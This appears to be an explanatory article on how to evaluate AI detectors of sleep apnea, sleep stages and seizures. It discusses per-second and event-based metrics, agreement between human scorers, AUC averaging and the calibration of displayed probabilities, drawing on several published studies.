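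The network takes in 180 seconds of signal at a time, which contains 14,400 ECG values and 180 oxygen values. It returns 60 scores, one for each second of the middle minute, and uses the minutes on either side as context. Sensors often came loose, and 16 percent of the oxygen values were missing overall, with 73 percent missing for one patient. The researchers kept most of these gaps in the data so that the network could learn to handle them.

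Post-processing has only two steps after a formula scales each raw score to between 0 and 1. The program marks the seconds that score above 0.5875, then discards marked runs shorter than 10 seconds. Bernardini and colleagues chose the 0.5875 threshold by trying different values on seven of the patients and keeping the one with the best per-second F1, which falls with both missed and falsely marked seconds. They did not choose it for the accuracy of the AHI or the severity class. The sleep recorder had no scalp electrodes to show when patients were awake, so the AHI probably counts events per hour of recording rather than per hour of sleep.

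The system was trained 30 times, each time leaving out a different patient and then testing on that patient. Before post-processing, the per-second F1 was 0.543. Using the ECG alone gave 0.471, and a simpler network that used only oxygen gave 0.399. A version of the same network had scored 0.916 at labelling whole minutes in the public ECG collection, where the recordings were much cleaner.

The system classified severity more accurately than it classified individual seconds. It put 20 of the 30 patients in the right severity class and was one class off for the other ten. Six of these errors overestimated the severity of the apnea, and four rated severe apnea as moderate. The physicians mainly wanted to find patients with moderate or severe apnea. In the paper's individual results, the system gave all 16 of these patients an AHI of at least 15, but only one of the other 14.

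Those results are encouraging, but the seven patients used to choose the threshold and other settings were also among the 30 test patients. Without them, the share in the right class falls from 67 to 61 percent. The sample is also small. Although none of the 30 patients was placed two or more classes off, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 10 percent. In the larger test by Shrivastava and colleagues, 6.7 percent of 261 patients were at least two classes off.

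### What a reader can see in four patients

Bernardini and colleagues print the predicted events for patients 15, 19 and 26 above the events that physicians scored. The paper also gives figures for every patient, and those for patient 1 are worth setting beside the other three:

| Patient | AHI from physicians | AHI from AIOSA | Severity from physicians | Severity from AIOSA | Share of disturbed seconds that AIOSA marked | Share of marked seconds that were correct | F1 |
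|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 41 | Severe | Severe | 61% | 56% | 0.58 |
| 15 | 43 | 20 | Severe | Moderate | 31% | 78% | 0.45 |
| 19 | 10 | 7 | Mild | Mild | 23% | 28% | 0.25 |
| 26 | 60 | 57 | Severe | Severe | 71% | 70% | 0.70 |

For patient 26, the two rows of events look broadly alike, and both the count and the class are right.

Patient 15 received the wrong class, but Bernardini and colleagues point out that the trace still shows clusters of events that could matter to a clinician. This is a good reason to have the trace, because an AHI of 20 would not show where the breathing was worst. Most of the marked seconds were correct, but AIOSA left more than two thirds of the disturbed seconds unmarked. A clinician who checked every bar would find most of them correct and might well trust the result, even though the patient had severe apnea.

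Patient 19 received the right class from poorly placed events. Nearly three quarters of the marked seconds fell outside the events that physicians had scored. Slight timing errors can't explain an F1 of 0.25, although Bernardini and colleagues correctly note that per-second measures lower the score of a correct event that is slightly shifted in time. If every predicted event had the right length of 20 seconds and only the timing was wrong, each would have to be 15 seconds off to give that F1. Many of the bars must have marked normal breathing, while many real events had no bar.

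In patient 1, the AHI was almost exactly right, at 41 against 40, but only because false events made up for missed ones. AIOSA missed 39 percent of the disturbed seconds, and 44 percent of the seconds it marked as disturbed were not. Anyone who saw only the AHI would call this one of the system's best results. A clinician who traced the count back to the recording would find that much of it came from stretches of normal breathing, provided she had signals in which she could recognise it.

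Tracing a predicted event back to a stretch of signal helps a clinician check it only if she can score the event from that signal, and in a stroke unit she might not be able to. AIOSA is designed to avoid recording airflow, so she would have only the ECG and oxygen signals. She could look for a fall in oxygen where the sensor was working, but she couldn't check whether breathing had stopped. The paper itself describes detecting apnea without PSG equipment as "impossible for a human scorer". Bernardini and colleagues also did not test their claim that figures of the per-second output help clinicians to interpret and validate the results. Physicians took part in the project, and the paper reports that experts found the results satisfactory, but no clinician read recordings with and without the trace.

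### Keeping the scores in view

Most of the information that post-processing removes is in the scores, so a program can display the scores alongside the events. Persyst, an EEG software company, does this in its seizure detector. One row, the Seizure Detection trend, marks a seizure when the signal passes the thresholds for probability and duration. Another row, the Seizure Probability trend, shows the network's score for every second, from 0 to 1. In Persyst's example, a bright red mark shows a detected seizure, and darker red in the probability row shows that the score was close to 1. The reader can jump from the mark to the EEG at that moment.

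In a guide to using the software with a reduced set of electrodes, Persyst (2025) lists a default probability threshold of 0.5 and a default duration threshold of 10 seconds. Under these settings, a stretch that scores 0.45 for a minute would not count as a seizure, and neither would one that scores 0.95 for eight seconds. Both would still appear in the probability row, where a neurologist could notice them and check the EEG. Users can change the thresholds for one patient and keep them for that patient's later recordings. Persyst notes that potential detections below the patient's threshold remain in the probability row, so a stricter setting reduces alarms without hiding the scores.

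An apnea program could do the same. A clinician would then see the 8-second and 9-second runs and the dip between them, and could decide from the airflow whether the two runs were one event.

The probability row still depends on the network. According to the Persyst guide, the detector finds 85 percent of seizures at the default settings and raises about one false alarm a day. Some of the missed seizures may have scored just under 0.5, and a careful reader could find those in the probability row. A seizure that scored 0.02 would look like normal brain activity there, and the reader would find it only by going through the EEG itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance document for an older version of the software, Persyst 12, states that readers should always interpret its quantitative EEG measures together with the original waveforms.

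## How accurate are the predictions second by second?

A bar on a trace helps a clinician only if it lies on or near a real event. Researchers check this by counting seconds or by counting events, and the same output can score well on one count and badly on the other.

### Counting seconds

To count seconds, a program compares the model's labels with the reference scoring. A true positive (TP) is a second that both mark as disturbed. A false positive (FP) is a second that only the model marks, and a false negative (FN) is one that only the human scorer marks. The usual measures are

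$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Sensitivity is the share of disturbed seconds that the model marked, and precision is the share of marked seconds that were disturbed. F1 combines the two and is closer to the lower one.

Suppose an apnea lasts 20 seconds and the model draws a 20-second bar that starts 8 seconds late. The bar misses the first 8 seconds of the apnea and covers 8 normal seconds after it, so sensitivity, precision and F1 are all 0.6 (12/20). Yet a doctor who jumped to the bar would see the apnea straight away. The same delay also lowers F1 more for shorter events. If the bar is as long as the apnea, F1 is 0.2 for a 10-second apnea and 0.87 for a 60-second one.

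None of these measures counts the normal seconds that the model correctly left unmarked. Accuracy, the share of all seconds labeled correctly, does count them, and there are so many that a useless program can score almost as high as a useful one. If each of the 126 events in the invented seven-hour night lasts 20 seconds, they fill 2,520 of its 25,200 seconds, so a program that marks nothing is 90 percent accurate. A program that starts and ends every mark 8 seconds late would still lead the doctor to every apnea, but it gets 16 seconds wrong per event and is only 92 percent accurate.

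Among the 57 test patients in the wearable study by Luszczynski and colleagues, disturbed breathing took up about 7 percent of sleep. The network labelled 94.6 percent of seconds correctly, but labelling every second as normal would have been right about 93 percent of the time. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.947, which is the average of the F1 scores for disturbed and normal seconds, weighted by how common each is. The F1 for disturbed seconds alone is about 0.64, calculated from the paper's other figures.

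Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides placed their marks at random, each as often as it really did. For the wearable network, kappa was 0.61.

### Counting events

A clinician is more likely to ask how many apneas the model found than how many seconds. To answer that, a program needs a rule for when a predicted event matches a real one. A common choice is intersection over union (IoU), the time the two share divided by the time that either covers:

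$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{seconds in both}}{\text{seconds in at least one}}$$

The late bar has an IoU of 12 / 28, or 0.43. It counts as a correct detection if the rule requires an IoU of at least 0.2, but as both a false alarm and a missed apnea if the rule requires at least 0.5. Sensitivity, precision and F1 then use the same formulas as before, with events in place of seconds.

Luszczynski and colleagues proposed this kind of evaluation for wearable apnea detection because they say the field has no standard method. They counted a prediction as a match if its IoU with a real event was at least 0.2. When each real event could match only one prediction, the network found 72 percent of events, and 67 percent of its predictions matched real events, for an F1 of 0.69. Allowing several fragments to match one event raised F1 only to 0.71, because the network rarely split events. For every 1,000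 real events, it produced about 9 extra fragments and merged about 27 events into others.

The network's AHI was off by only 2.8 events per hour on average, even though a third of its bars matched no scored event.

### How far human scorers agree

Reference scoring is uncertain, which limits how well any model can appear to do. Thorey, Bou Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *AI vs Humans for the diagnosis of sleep apnea*, had five experienced technicians score the same 52 PSGs. They compared each technician with a consensus of the other four, which kept whatever at least two of them had marked. A match required an IoU of 0.3. The technicians' F1 on single breathing events averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.58. A network that predicts the position and length of each event scored 0.57.

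The network did about as well as a trained technician. Its lead of 0.02 means little because F1 varied widely between recordings, with a standard deviation above 0.2. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the researchers tested the network against a consensus of the four best technicians, but tested all but one of the technicians against a panel that included the weakest scorer. AIOSA's per-second F1 of 0.543 in stroke patients isn't comparable with the technicians' 0.55, which is based on events rather than seconds.

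*Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, a 2024 study, provides the most detailed recent figures on second-by-second agreement. Ten experts from seven sleep centres scored 50 recordings. On average, two experts gave the same label to 94 percent of seconds, but kappa was only 0.32 because most of that agreement was about normal breathing. Kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.54 across pairs of experts. All ten put the sleeper in the same severity class in only 34 percent of cases.

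The experts disagreed more about whether an event had happened than about when. When at least one of the ten marked an event, typically only three did. Those who marked the same event usually placed its start within about a second of each other and its end within about six seconds. However, all ten were correcting marks made by the same automatic scoring program, so some of this agreement on timing may come from the software.

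Human scorers can agree much more closely. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), three scorers, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed the rules together before separately scoring 30 patients. Kappa was 0.955 for apneas and 0.929 for hypopneas. These figures are for 30-second epochs, so two scorers can mark events 20 seconds apart and still agree. But the longer unit probably explains only part of the difference, because kappa rose only from 0.61 to 0.68 when Luszczynski and colleagues regrouped their network's output into 30-second units. Joint training, and the use of three scorers instead of ten from seven centres, may well matter more.

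If a clinician looks at a bar and sees no event, the model may be wrong, or this may be one of the many events on which experts disagree. A test against a single scorer can't distinguish these cases. A model could also get a high F1 in such a test by learning that scorer's habits.

### Sleep stages in five-second steps

Testing fine-grained sleep staging is harder still, because scorers normally label 30-second epochs. For *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs*, Follin, Christensen and colleagues (2026) had one person score 48,000 five-second segments from 100 PSGs, about 40 minutes from each, as a finer reference. The same person had also scored the 30-second epochs, with at least a year between the two scorings, so differences between them should come mainly from segment length.

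The shorter segments revealed far more changes of stage, at 1.70 per minute compared with 0.21 in the epochs. They also contained more wakefulness, at 8.4 percent of the time compared with 5.4 percent. The researchers then ran U-Sleep, the network trained on 30-second labels, and compared it with a version that they had trained further on some of the five-second labels:

| Scorer | F1 against the human scorer | Stage changes per minute |
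|---|---|---|
| Original U-Sleep | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| U-Sleep after further training | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Human scorer | – | 1.70 |

Further training clearly helped, but the network still produced about a fifth fewer stage changes than the human. F1 penalises this only slightly. If the network misses a five-second awakening, it gets one of that minute's 12 segments wrong but misses two stage changes, one into wakefulness and one out of it. Even if the number of changes matched, the network could have put them in the wrong places.

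The missing changes could matter for diagnosis. In *High-resolution sleep fragmentation assessment in narcolepsy type 1 and their non-narcoleptic siblings*, U-Sleep scored the sleep of 125 people with narcolepsy in five-second steps. Those with severe symptoms switched between sleep and wakefulness more often than the others, but this difference didn't appear in the 30-second scoring.

An F1 of 0.81 measures agreement with only one person, and there are no standard rules for scoring such short segments. *An inter-rater variability study between human and automatic scorers in 5-s mini-epochs* gives the lack of a standard procedure as a likely reason scorers agreed less on five-second segments than on epochs.

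### A shared standard for seizures

Seizure researchers have gone further towards common rules. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, ask developers to report both kinds of count. The per-second count uses one label per second, which they regard as the resolution to expect from a human annotator. They leave out accuracy and specificity (the share of normal seconds left unmarked), because seizures are so rare that both come out extremely high. The event count follows four rules:

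- Any overlap between a prediction and a seizure counts as a detection, however short.
- A prediction also counts if it overlaps the 30 seconds before the seizure or the 60 seconds after it.
- Events less than 90 seconds apart become one event.
- Events longer than five minutes become several.

The tolerance exists because brain activity often changes gradually, so experts find it hard to say exactly when a seizure starts and stops. Dan and colleagues call their settings somewhat arbitrary and expect some users to adapt them. The choice of rule makes a large difference. This is how late a 20-second prediction can be and still match a 20-second event:

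| Matching rule | Longest delay that still counts |
|---|---|
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 6.7 seconds |
| IoU of at least 0.3 (Thorey and colleagues) | 10.8 seconds |
| IoU of at least 0.2 (Luszczynski and colleagues) | 13.3 seconds |
| Any overlap | Just under 20 seconds |
| Any overlap, with SzCORE's tolerance | Just under 80 seconds |

Under the SzCORE rules for scoring by event, a detector can be credited with finding a seizure without marking any second of it. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) scored four detectors by event and by second on recordings from Temple University Hospital. The best had an event F1 of 0.71 and a per-second F1 of 0.54, and the weakest had 0.36 and 0.10. Across their datasets, three of the detectors mostly marked seizures late, with median delays of 8 to 26 seconds, and the fourth was usually early. A neurologist who jumped to a late mark would have to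 scroll back to see how the seizure began.

Counting any overlap as a detection also favours long seizures. In *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues (2016) point out that a five-minute seizure involving every EEG channel counts as detected if the program flags 30 seconds of it in one channel. *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors* likewise concludes that event counts alone can make a detector look better than it is.

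A blank trace gets an event F1 of 0 under the scoring rules of *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a set of EEG tasks for AI agents.

Even with such generous matching, detectors do poorly on unfamiliar patients. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of unpublished EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. The best performer was SeizureTransformer, the network that scores every sample of the signal. It found 37 percent of seizures, 29 percent of its detections were real seizures, and its event F1 was 0.32. Nearly all the developers had reported much better results on data they chose themselves.

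In the test by Mohammadi and Zarei, SeizureTransformer had an event F1 of 0.62. The test recordings came from a hospital that had also supplied some of the model's training data, though from other patients. The two groups also calculated their scores differently. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues averaged the results of individual patients, so a patient with one seizure counted as much as a patient with 50. Mohammadi and Zarei pooled all the seizures, so a patient with only one had very little effect on the score.

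### How many tests a recording contains

For 15 of the 65 Danish patients, all five of the leading algorithms had an F1 of zero. Errors cluster in this way because neighbouring scores draw on much of the same signal, and the patient's anatomy and sensors stay the same all night. A model that is wrong about one second of a recording therefore tends to be wrong about the next, and often about similar stretches for the rest of the night. This makes the 20 scores from a 20-second apnea much closer to one independent test of the model than to 20.

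False alarms also cluster in particular patients. Mathieson and colleagues traced the causes of a seizure detector's false alarms in 20 newborns. At the most sensitive setting, breathing movements caused 278 false alarms, 232 of them in one baby. A second baby accounted for 104 of the 149 caused by sweat. An average false-alarm rate across all 20 babies would not accurately describe these two or most of the others.

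The results are less certain than they would be if every second were independent, because seconds and seizures are clustered within patients. The Temple recordings last 128 hours, or about 460,000 seconds, and SeizureTransformer found 195 of their 340 seizures (57 percent). If each seizure were an independent test, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 52 to 63 percent. Mohammadi and Zarei instead repeatedly drew random samples of whole patients, and their interval runs from 40 to 72 percent. About 37 independent seizures would give an interval that wide, which is fewer than the 43 patients in the test. Treating each second as independent would give an even narrower and more misleading interval than treating each seizure as independent.

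### Matching the metric to the display

*Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm* argues that the right measure also depends on what the clinician will see. The argument concerns the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against specificity as the threshold changes. The area under it is 1 if every seizure second scores higher than every normal second, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

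With M patients, there are two ways to get a single figure. One is to calculate each patient's AUC and average them:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{AUC}_j$$

The other is to apply each threshold θ to all the patients, average their sensitivities (SE) and specificities (SP), and take the area under the curve of these averages:

$$\overline{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} SE_j(\theta), \qquad \overline{SP}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} SP_j(\theta)$$

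Suppose baby A's normal seconds all score 0.1 and her seizures 0.4, while baby B's normal seconds score 0.5 and his seizures 0.9. Each baby's AUC is 1, so the average is 1. A threshold shared by both babies does worse:

| Threshold | Baby A | Baby B | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | All correct | All normal seconds marked | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | All seizures missed | All normal seconds marked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
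| 0.7 | All seizures missed | All correct | 0.5 | 1 |

The area under the pooled curve is 0.75. This is the appropriate measure if the screen shows only "seizure" or "no seizure", because the same threshold then applies to every baby. If the screen shows the probability trace, the clinician can see a clear step up from each baby's usual level, so the average area for individual babies, which is 1, is a better measure of how useful the trace is to her.

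This is a sound reason not to advertise a yes/no alarm with the average of individual AUCs. The case for using that average with a trace is weaker, because it assumes that clinicians judge each rise against the patient's own background. The paper notes that a clinician who ignores everything below, say, 70 percent has in effect chosen a threshold. For her, the pooled figure would be more accurate even with a trace on the screen.

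The average also leaves out patients who have no seizures, because sensitivity, and therefore AUC, can't be calculated for them. This means it doesn't reflect false alarms in those patients, which could lead to needless treatment.

Either version of the AUC can be high even when most of the seconds marked as seizure are normal. Suppose seizures fill 1 percent of a day, and a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 percent. It marks about 14 minutes of seizure and 71 minutes of normal brain activity, so its precision is only 16 percent. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance of a seizure.

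Some software, such as Persyst's, lets the user set a threshold for each patient. With a threshold of 0.3 for baby A and 0.7 for baby B, a yes/no display would contain no errors. But the clinician would have to choose those values from the traces before she knew which rises were seizures.

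## Can the displayed probabilities be taken at face value?

Many programs show a score between 0 and 1 for each second, and some call it a probability. That name is accurate only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often seconds with that score fall within an event. For example, about 800 of every 1,000 seconds scored 0.8 should fall within an event.

Even a calibrated score is easy to misread. Neighbouring seconds tend to be right or wrong together, so if 1,000 seconds scored 0.8 form 50 bars of 20 seconds each, a clinician should expect roughly 40 real events and 10 false ones, rather than 50 real events with four wrong seconds in each. Calibration is also an average over many patients, so in a patient who has no events, any second scored 0.8 is a false alarm, even if the model is well calibrated overall.

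### Comparing scores with outcomes

To test calibration, researchers group seconds with similar scores and plot the share of each group's seconds that lie in events against the group's average score. Calibrated scores fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. *VOLTA* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues with popularising these reliability diagrams for modern neural networks.

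A single number, the expected calibration error (ECE), summarises the plot. If group b contains $n_b$ of the n seconds, with an average score of $s_b$ and a share $o_b$ in events, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b - s_b \rvert$$

Here is an invented recording of 10,000 seconds:

| Average score | Seconds | Seconds in events | Share in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 138 | 1.7% |
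| 0.5 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

A displayed probability of 0.5 is twice the true frequency, even though the expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.07. Easy normal seconds dominate the ECE, as they do accuracy, so a low ECE is little evidence that the scores a clinician would want to check are well calibrated.

### How training distorts the scores

Most of these networks train by minimising a penalty called cross-entropy. If the true probability of an event is p and the network displays p′, the average penalty is

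$$-p \ln p' - (1-p)\ln(1-p')$$

This is lowest when p′ = p, so an ideal network with unlimited data would be calibrated. But events are rare, and a network can do well in training by almost never predicting them. Developers therefore often multiply the penalty by a larger weight, $w_1$, for event seconds than the weight for normal seconds, $w_0$. The penalty becomes

$$-w_1\, p \ln p' - w_0\,(1-p)\ln(1-p')$$

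Setting its derivative with respect to p′ to zero gives a different optimum:

$$p' = \frac{w_1 p}{w_1 p + w_0 (1-p)}$$

If event seconds have three times the weight of normal ones during training, a displayed 0.5 means a true probability of 0.25, and a displayed 0.9 means 0.75. The outputs in the invented recording follow this conversion exactly. The network's only fault is that its developers trained it to display something other than a probability.

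Discarding normal seconds has the same effect. *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG* (Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues, 2024) had about 50 non-seizure segments for every seizure segment, but used only five in each round of training. This is equivalent to giving seizures ten times the weight, and the paper also re-weighted the penalty. It calls the network's output "probability-like". For an ideal network, the discarding alone would make a displayed 0.5 mean a true probability of 1 in 11, or 9 percent. A real network's output can be higher or lower than the ideal, so finding out what 0.5 means for this one would require a reliability diagram.

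Some older seizure detectors are support vector machines, which train with a different penalty, the hinge loss. If y is +1 for a seizure and −1 for normal activity, and s is the raw score, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y s)$$

For any second that is more likely than not to be a seizure, the average penalty is lowest at a score of s = 1, whether the true probability is 55 or 95 percent. A program can convert raw scores to values between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, but seconds with either probability would then ideally show 0.73. In practice the scores vary, and higher ones usually mean that a seizure is more likely, but the training does not ensure that a displayed 0.73 means a 73 percent chance of seizure.

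Smoothing changes the scores again after training. Hogan and colleagues average their network's output over 32 seconds, so a 12-second seizure that the network scored perfectly would peak at only 12/32, or 0.375. Most of the seizures their system missed lasted less than 30 seconds.

The threshold that gives the best F1 can also be a clue to poor calibration. Marking one more second raises the expected F1 only if that second's true probability of being in an event is more than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. Bernardini and colleagues' best threshold was 0.5875, which suggests that seconds scored between 0.5 and 0.5875 lay in events less than half the time. But they chose it on only seven patients, so the difference between neighbouring thresholds could be chance.

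### Recalibrating the scores

Developers can often correct scores after training, using scored recordings that the network has not seen. The simplest method is temperature scaling. It takes the raw score z that the network computes before the sigmoid and divides it by a constant T:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.81. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), the method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 85 to 95 percent on images of cervical cells without changing how well the models separated the classes. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which concerns the optical pulse signal, also notes that the method leaves the ranking and accuracy unchanged.

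Temperature scaling suits a network that is too confident in both directions, but it can't undo class weighting. It divides the raw score z by a constant T, so a probability of 0.5, where z = 0, stays at 0.5 whatever T is. A weight ratio of 3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to every raw score, and the correction has to subtract it. Platt scaling can do this because it fits both a multiplier and an added constant. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never falls.

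All three methods keep the seconds in the same order by score, apart from ties, so recalibration doesn't improve how well a model separates events from normal signal. The program must adjust the threshold along with the scores. If it corrects the scores for class weighting but keeps the old threshold of 0.5, some bars will shrink or disappear.

### Uncertain models and ambiguous signals

A middling score may mean that the model can't classify a signal that experts would find clear, perhaps because its training data included few similar patients. It may also mean that the signal is ambiguous and experts would disagree about it. A clinician can't tell which from the score alone. In the first case, an expert can classify the signal by looking at it, but in the second, her answer may be one of several reasonable ones.

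*Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* (2023) gives an example of an ambiguous signal, a 30-second epoch in which a breathing event had caused an arousal. Of the twelve experts who scored it, seven chose N2, four chose the lighter stage N1 and one chose wake. A model output of 0.58 for N2 would accurately reflect expert opinion, and more training could not make the signal less ambiguous.

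Researchers sometimes can't tell whether ambiguous outputs come from the patient's sleep or from a limit of the model. *Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* found more ambiguous outputs in people with this disorder, whose muscles stay active during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, than in people with sleep apnea, but it leaves the cause open. *A continuous approach to explain insomnia and subjective-objective sleep discrepancy*, a study of 927 recordings, treats the probability of wake during a sleep epoch as a measure of wakefulness intruding on sleep. This interpretation is plausible, and Feige, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *About Digitalisation and AI, Data Protection, Data Exchange, Data Mining*, also suggest that uncertain epochs may contain mixed brain states, but a network that performs poorly on insomnia patients could produce the same probabilities.

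Running several networks on the same signal helps somewhat. Two networks can average 0.5 for N2 and 0.5 for N3 because both give those probabilities, or because one gives N2 a probability of 1 and the other gives N3 a probability of 1. The conflict between outputs in the second case suggests that the answer depends on chance differences in training.

Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, tested both signals on 80 recordings that five experts had each scored. They measured how evenly the averaged output was spread over the stages (its entropy) and how much the networks differed from one another. For the 55 patients with sleep apnea, entropy alone predicted expert disagreement on an epoch with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for differences between networks and 0.83 for the two together. Entropy rose most near changes of stage. Since both measures rise when experts disagree,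 neither isolates the uncertainty that comes from the model itself.

### The hypnodensity graph

The best evidence on whether a model's probabilities match expert opinion comes from sleep staging. A conventional hypnogram shows one stage per epoch, which the sleep physician Sebastiaan Overeem calls "false certainty" in myScience's *How these sleep scientists are embracing uncertainty*. A hypnodensity graph shows the probability of every stage as stacked coloured bands whose heights add up to 1.

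Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues introduced the graph in *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy* (2018). They trained networks on several thousand recordings, using segments of 5 or 15 seconds. Accuracy was highest at 30 seconds and only slightly lower at 5, and they concluded that scoring in 30-second epochs was obsolete. But as with U-Sleep, a test against one label per epoch couldn't show that the finer output was right. Their final system, which averages 16 networks, also uses 15-second segments.

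The graphs of people with type 1 narcolepsy showed unusual mixtures of wake, N2 and REM sleep. The researchers turned this into a measurement for each epoch:

$$\Phi = p_W\, p_{N2} + p_W\, p_{REM} + p_{N2}\, p_{REM}$$

Φ is 0 when one stage has all the probability and reaches its maximum of one third when the three stages are equally likely. The most useful feature for diagnosis was how soon the running total of Φ reached 5 percent of its total for the night. With this and other features, the system identified 91 percent of narcolepsy patients in the test data and correctly cleared 96 percent of the others. In French and Chinese groups not used to develop it, the system identified 93 percent of narcolepsy patients and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others.

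So the probabilities carried diagnostic information that a hypnogram discards, but they don't have to be calibrated to do this. If the network systematically displayed 0.3 where 0.2 was correct, the mixtures could still separate patients from other people.

Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, compared a model's probabilities directly with the spread of expert opinion. They used 95 recordings and a commercial program from Philips, which employed six of the nine authors. Agreement is given as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical:

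| Recordings | Experts per recording | Epochs on which all experts agreed | Correlation, all stages | Correlation, N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 46% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 9 | 38% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 12 | 32% | 0.91 | 0.74 |

These recordings were new to the program, and the overall correlation was above 0.8 for every one. This is good evidence that its graph broadly follows expert opinion. The correlation was lowest for N1, the stage experts also find hardest to agree on. A high correlation is easier to reach for a stage such as REM, because most epochs are clearly REM or clearly not, and errors on the few disputed ones barely lower it. The comparison used 30-second epochs and covered only sleep stages, so it doesn't validate a per-second probability of apnea or seizure.

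When the probabilities match expert opinion, adding them up gives a better estimate of the time spent in a sleep stage than counting labels. For one patient in *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep*, the time in N1 ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes depending on which of the 12 experts scored the night. Adding up the experts' probabilities gave 78 minutes, the same as averaging their 12 totals. A hypnogram based on majority votes gave only 62, because majority voting discards the many epochs in which only a minority chose N1.

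### Training on several scorers

The program that Bakker and colleagues tested had learned from several experts' scores for each recording. Fiorillo, Pedroncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases*, measured what such training changes. They used three collections in which five or six experts had scored every recording. Networks usually train on the majority vote, so an epoch that three experts call N2 and two call N3 counts as wholly N2. Fiorillo and colleagues mixed the vote with the experts' actual shares:

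$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{majority label} + \alpha\cdot\text{share of experts}$$

With α = 0.5, the target for that epoch is 0.8 for N2 and 0.2 for N3.

This raised the similarity between the networks' graphs and the experts' by up to 6.4 percent, but one of the two networks remained overconfident. On the 70 recordings where experts agreed least, that network was the more accurate of the two, with an F1 of 0.82 against 0.76. But its probabilities matched the experts' less closely (0.817 against 0.836, where 1 is a perfect match), so they were a worse guide to where experts would disagree.

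The target of a displayed probability can be either the experts' majority label or the label a randomly chosen expert would give. If seven of 12 experts choose N2, a model that always predicts the majority correctly can display 1 for N2 and be perfectly calibrated against the majority label. A model meant to show the chance that a randomly chosen expert would say N2 should display 0.58. An ECE calculated against majority votes is lower for the first model, so a clinician needs to know which target the developer used.

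Dei Rossi and colleagues found that a model may not need several scorers per recording. They trained networks on as many as 27,494 recordings from many sources, without using several experts' labels for the same night. On the 80 recordings with five scorers, which came from datasets not used in training, the averaged output had a similarity to expert opinion of 0.947 for healthy people and 0.939 for apnea patients. They argue that training on a large collection scored in many styles is enough.

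However, cosine similarity, the measure they used, can stay high even when a model is overconfident. If experts split four to one and the model gives the majority stage a probability of 1, the similarity is still 0.97. With a three-to-two split it is 0.83. A model could reach a high average by confidently choosing the majority stage, so these results show that the model's probabilities are broadly similar to the split among experts but don't establish calibration.

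Middling probabilities are still useful as warnings. In *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* (2021), a model labelled 82.7 percent of all epochs correctly. In the 63.3 percent of epochs where both the model and the experts were certain, it labelled 97.8 percent correctly. But in ordinary practice, one person scores each recording, so a clinician would know only which epochs the model was certain about.

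### Cleaner traces from larger models

Hogan and colleagues trained five versions of their seizure detector, with 39,000 to 21 million parameters. They plot the outputs for 10 hours of one baby's EEG below an expert's markings. The smallest version's trace often rises during normal activity. The larger versions' traces stay low between seizures and high during them. The researchers say this "ease of interpretation" would help clinicians who use the trace in real time.

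The largest version's trace looks cleaner partly because the model performs better. On recordings from Helsinki, it raised about a tenth as many false alarms per hour as the smallest version. A trace with fewer false peaks also takes less time to read.

A trace can become cleaner without becoming more accurate. Suppose two models mark the same seconds as seizure, and 75 percent of those seconds are seizures. One model scores them all 0.75 and the other scores them all 0.99. The second trace has taller, sharper peaks and looks more trustworthy, but only the first is calibrated. A false alarm at 0.99 also gives the clinician less reason to check the EEG than one at 0.75.

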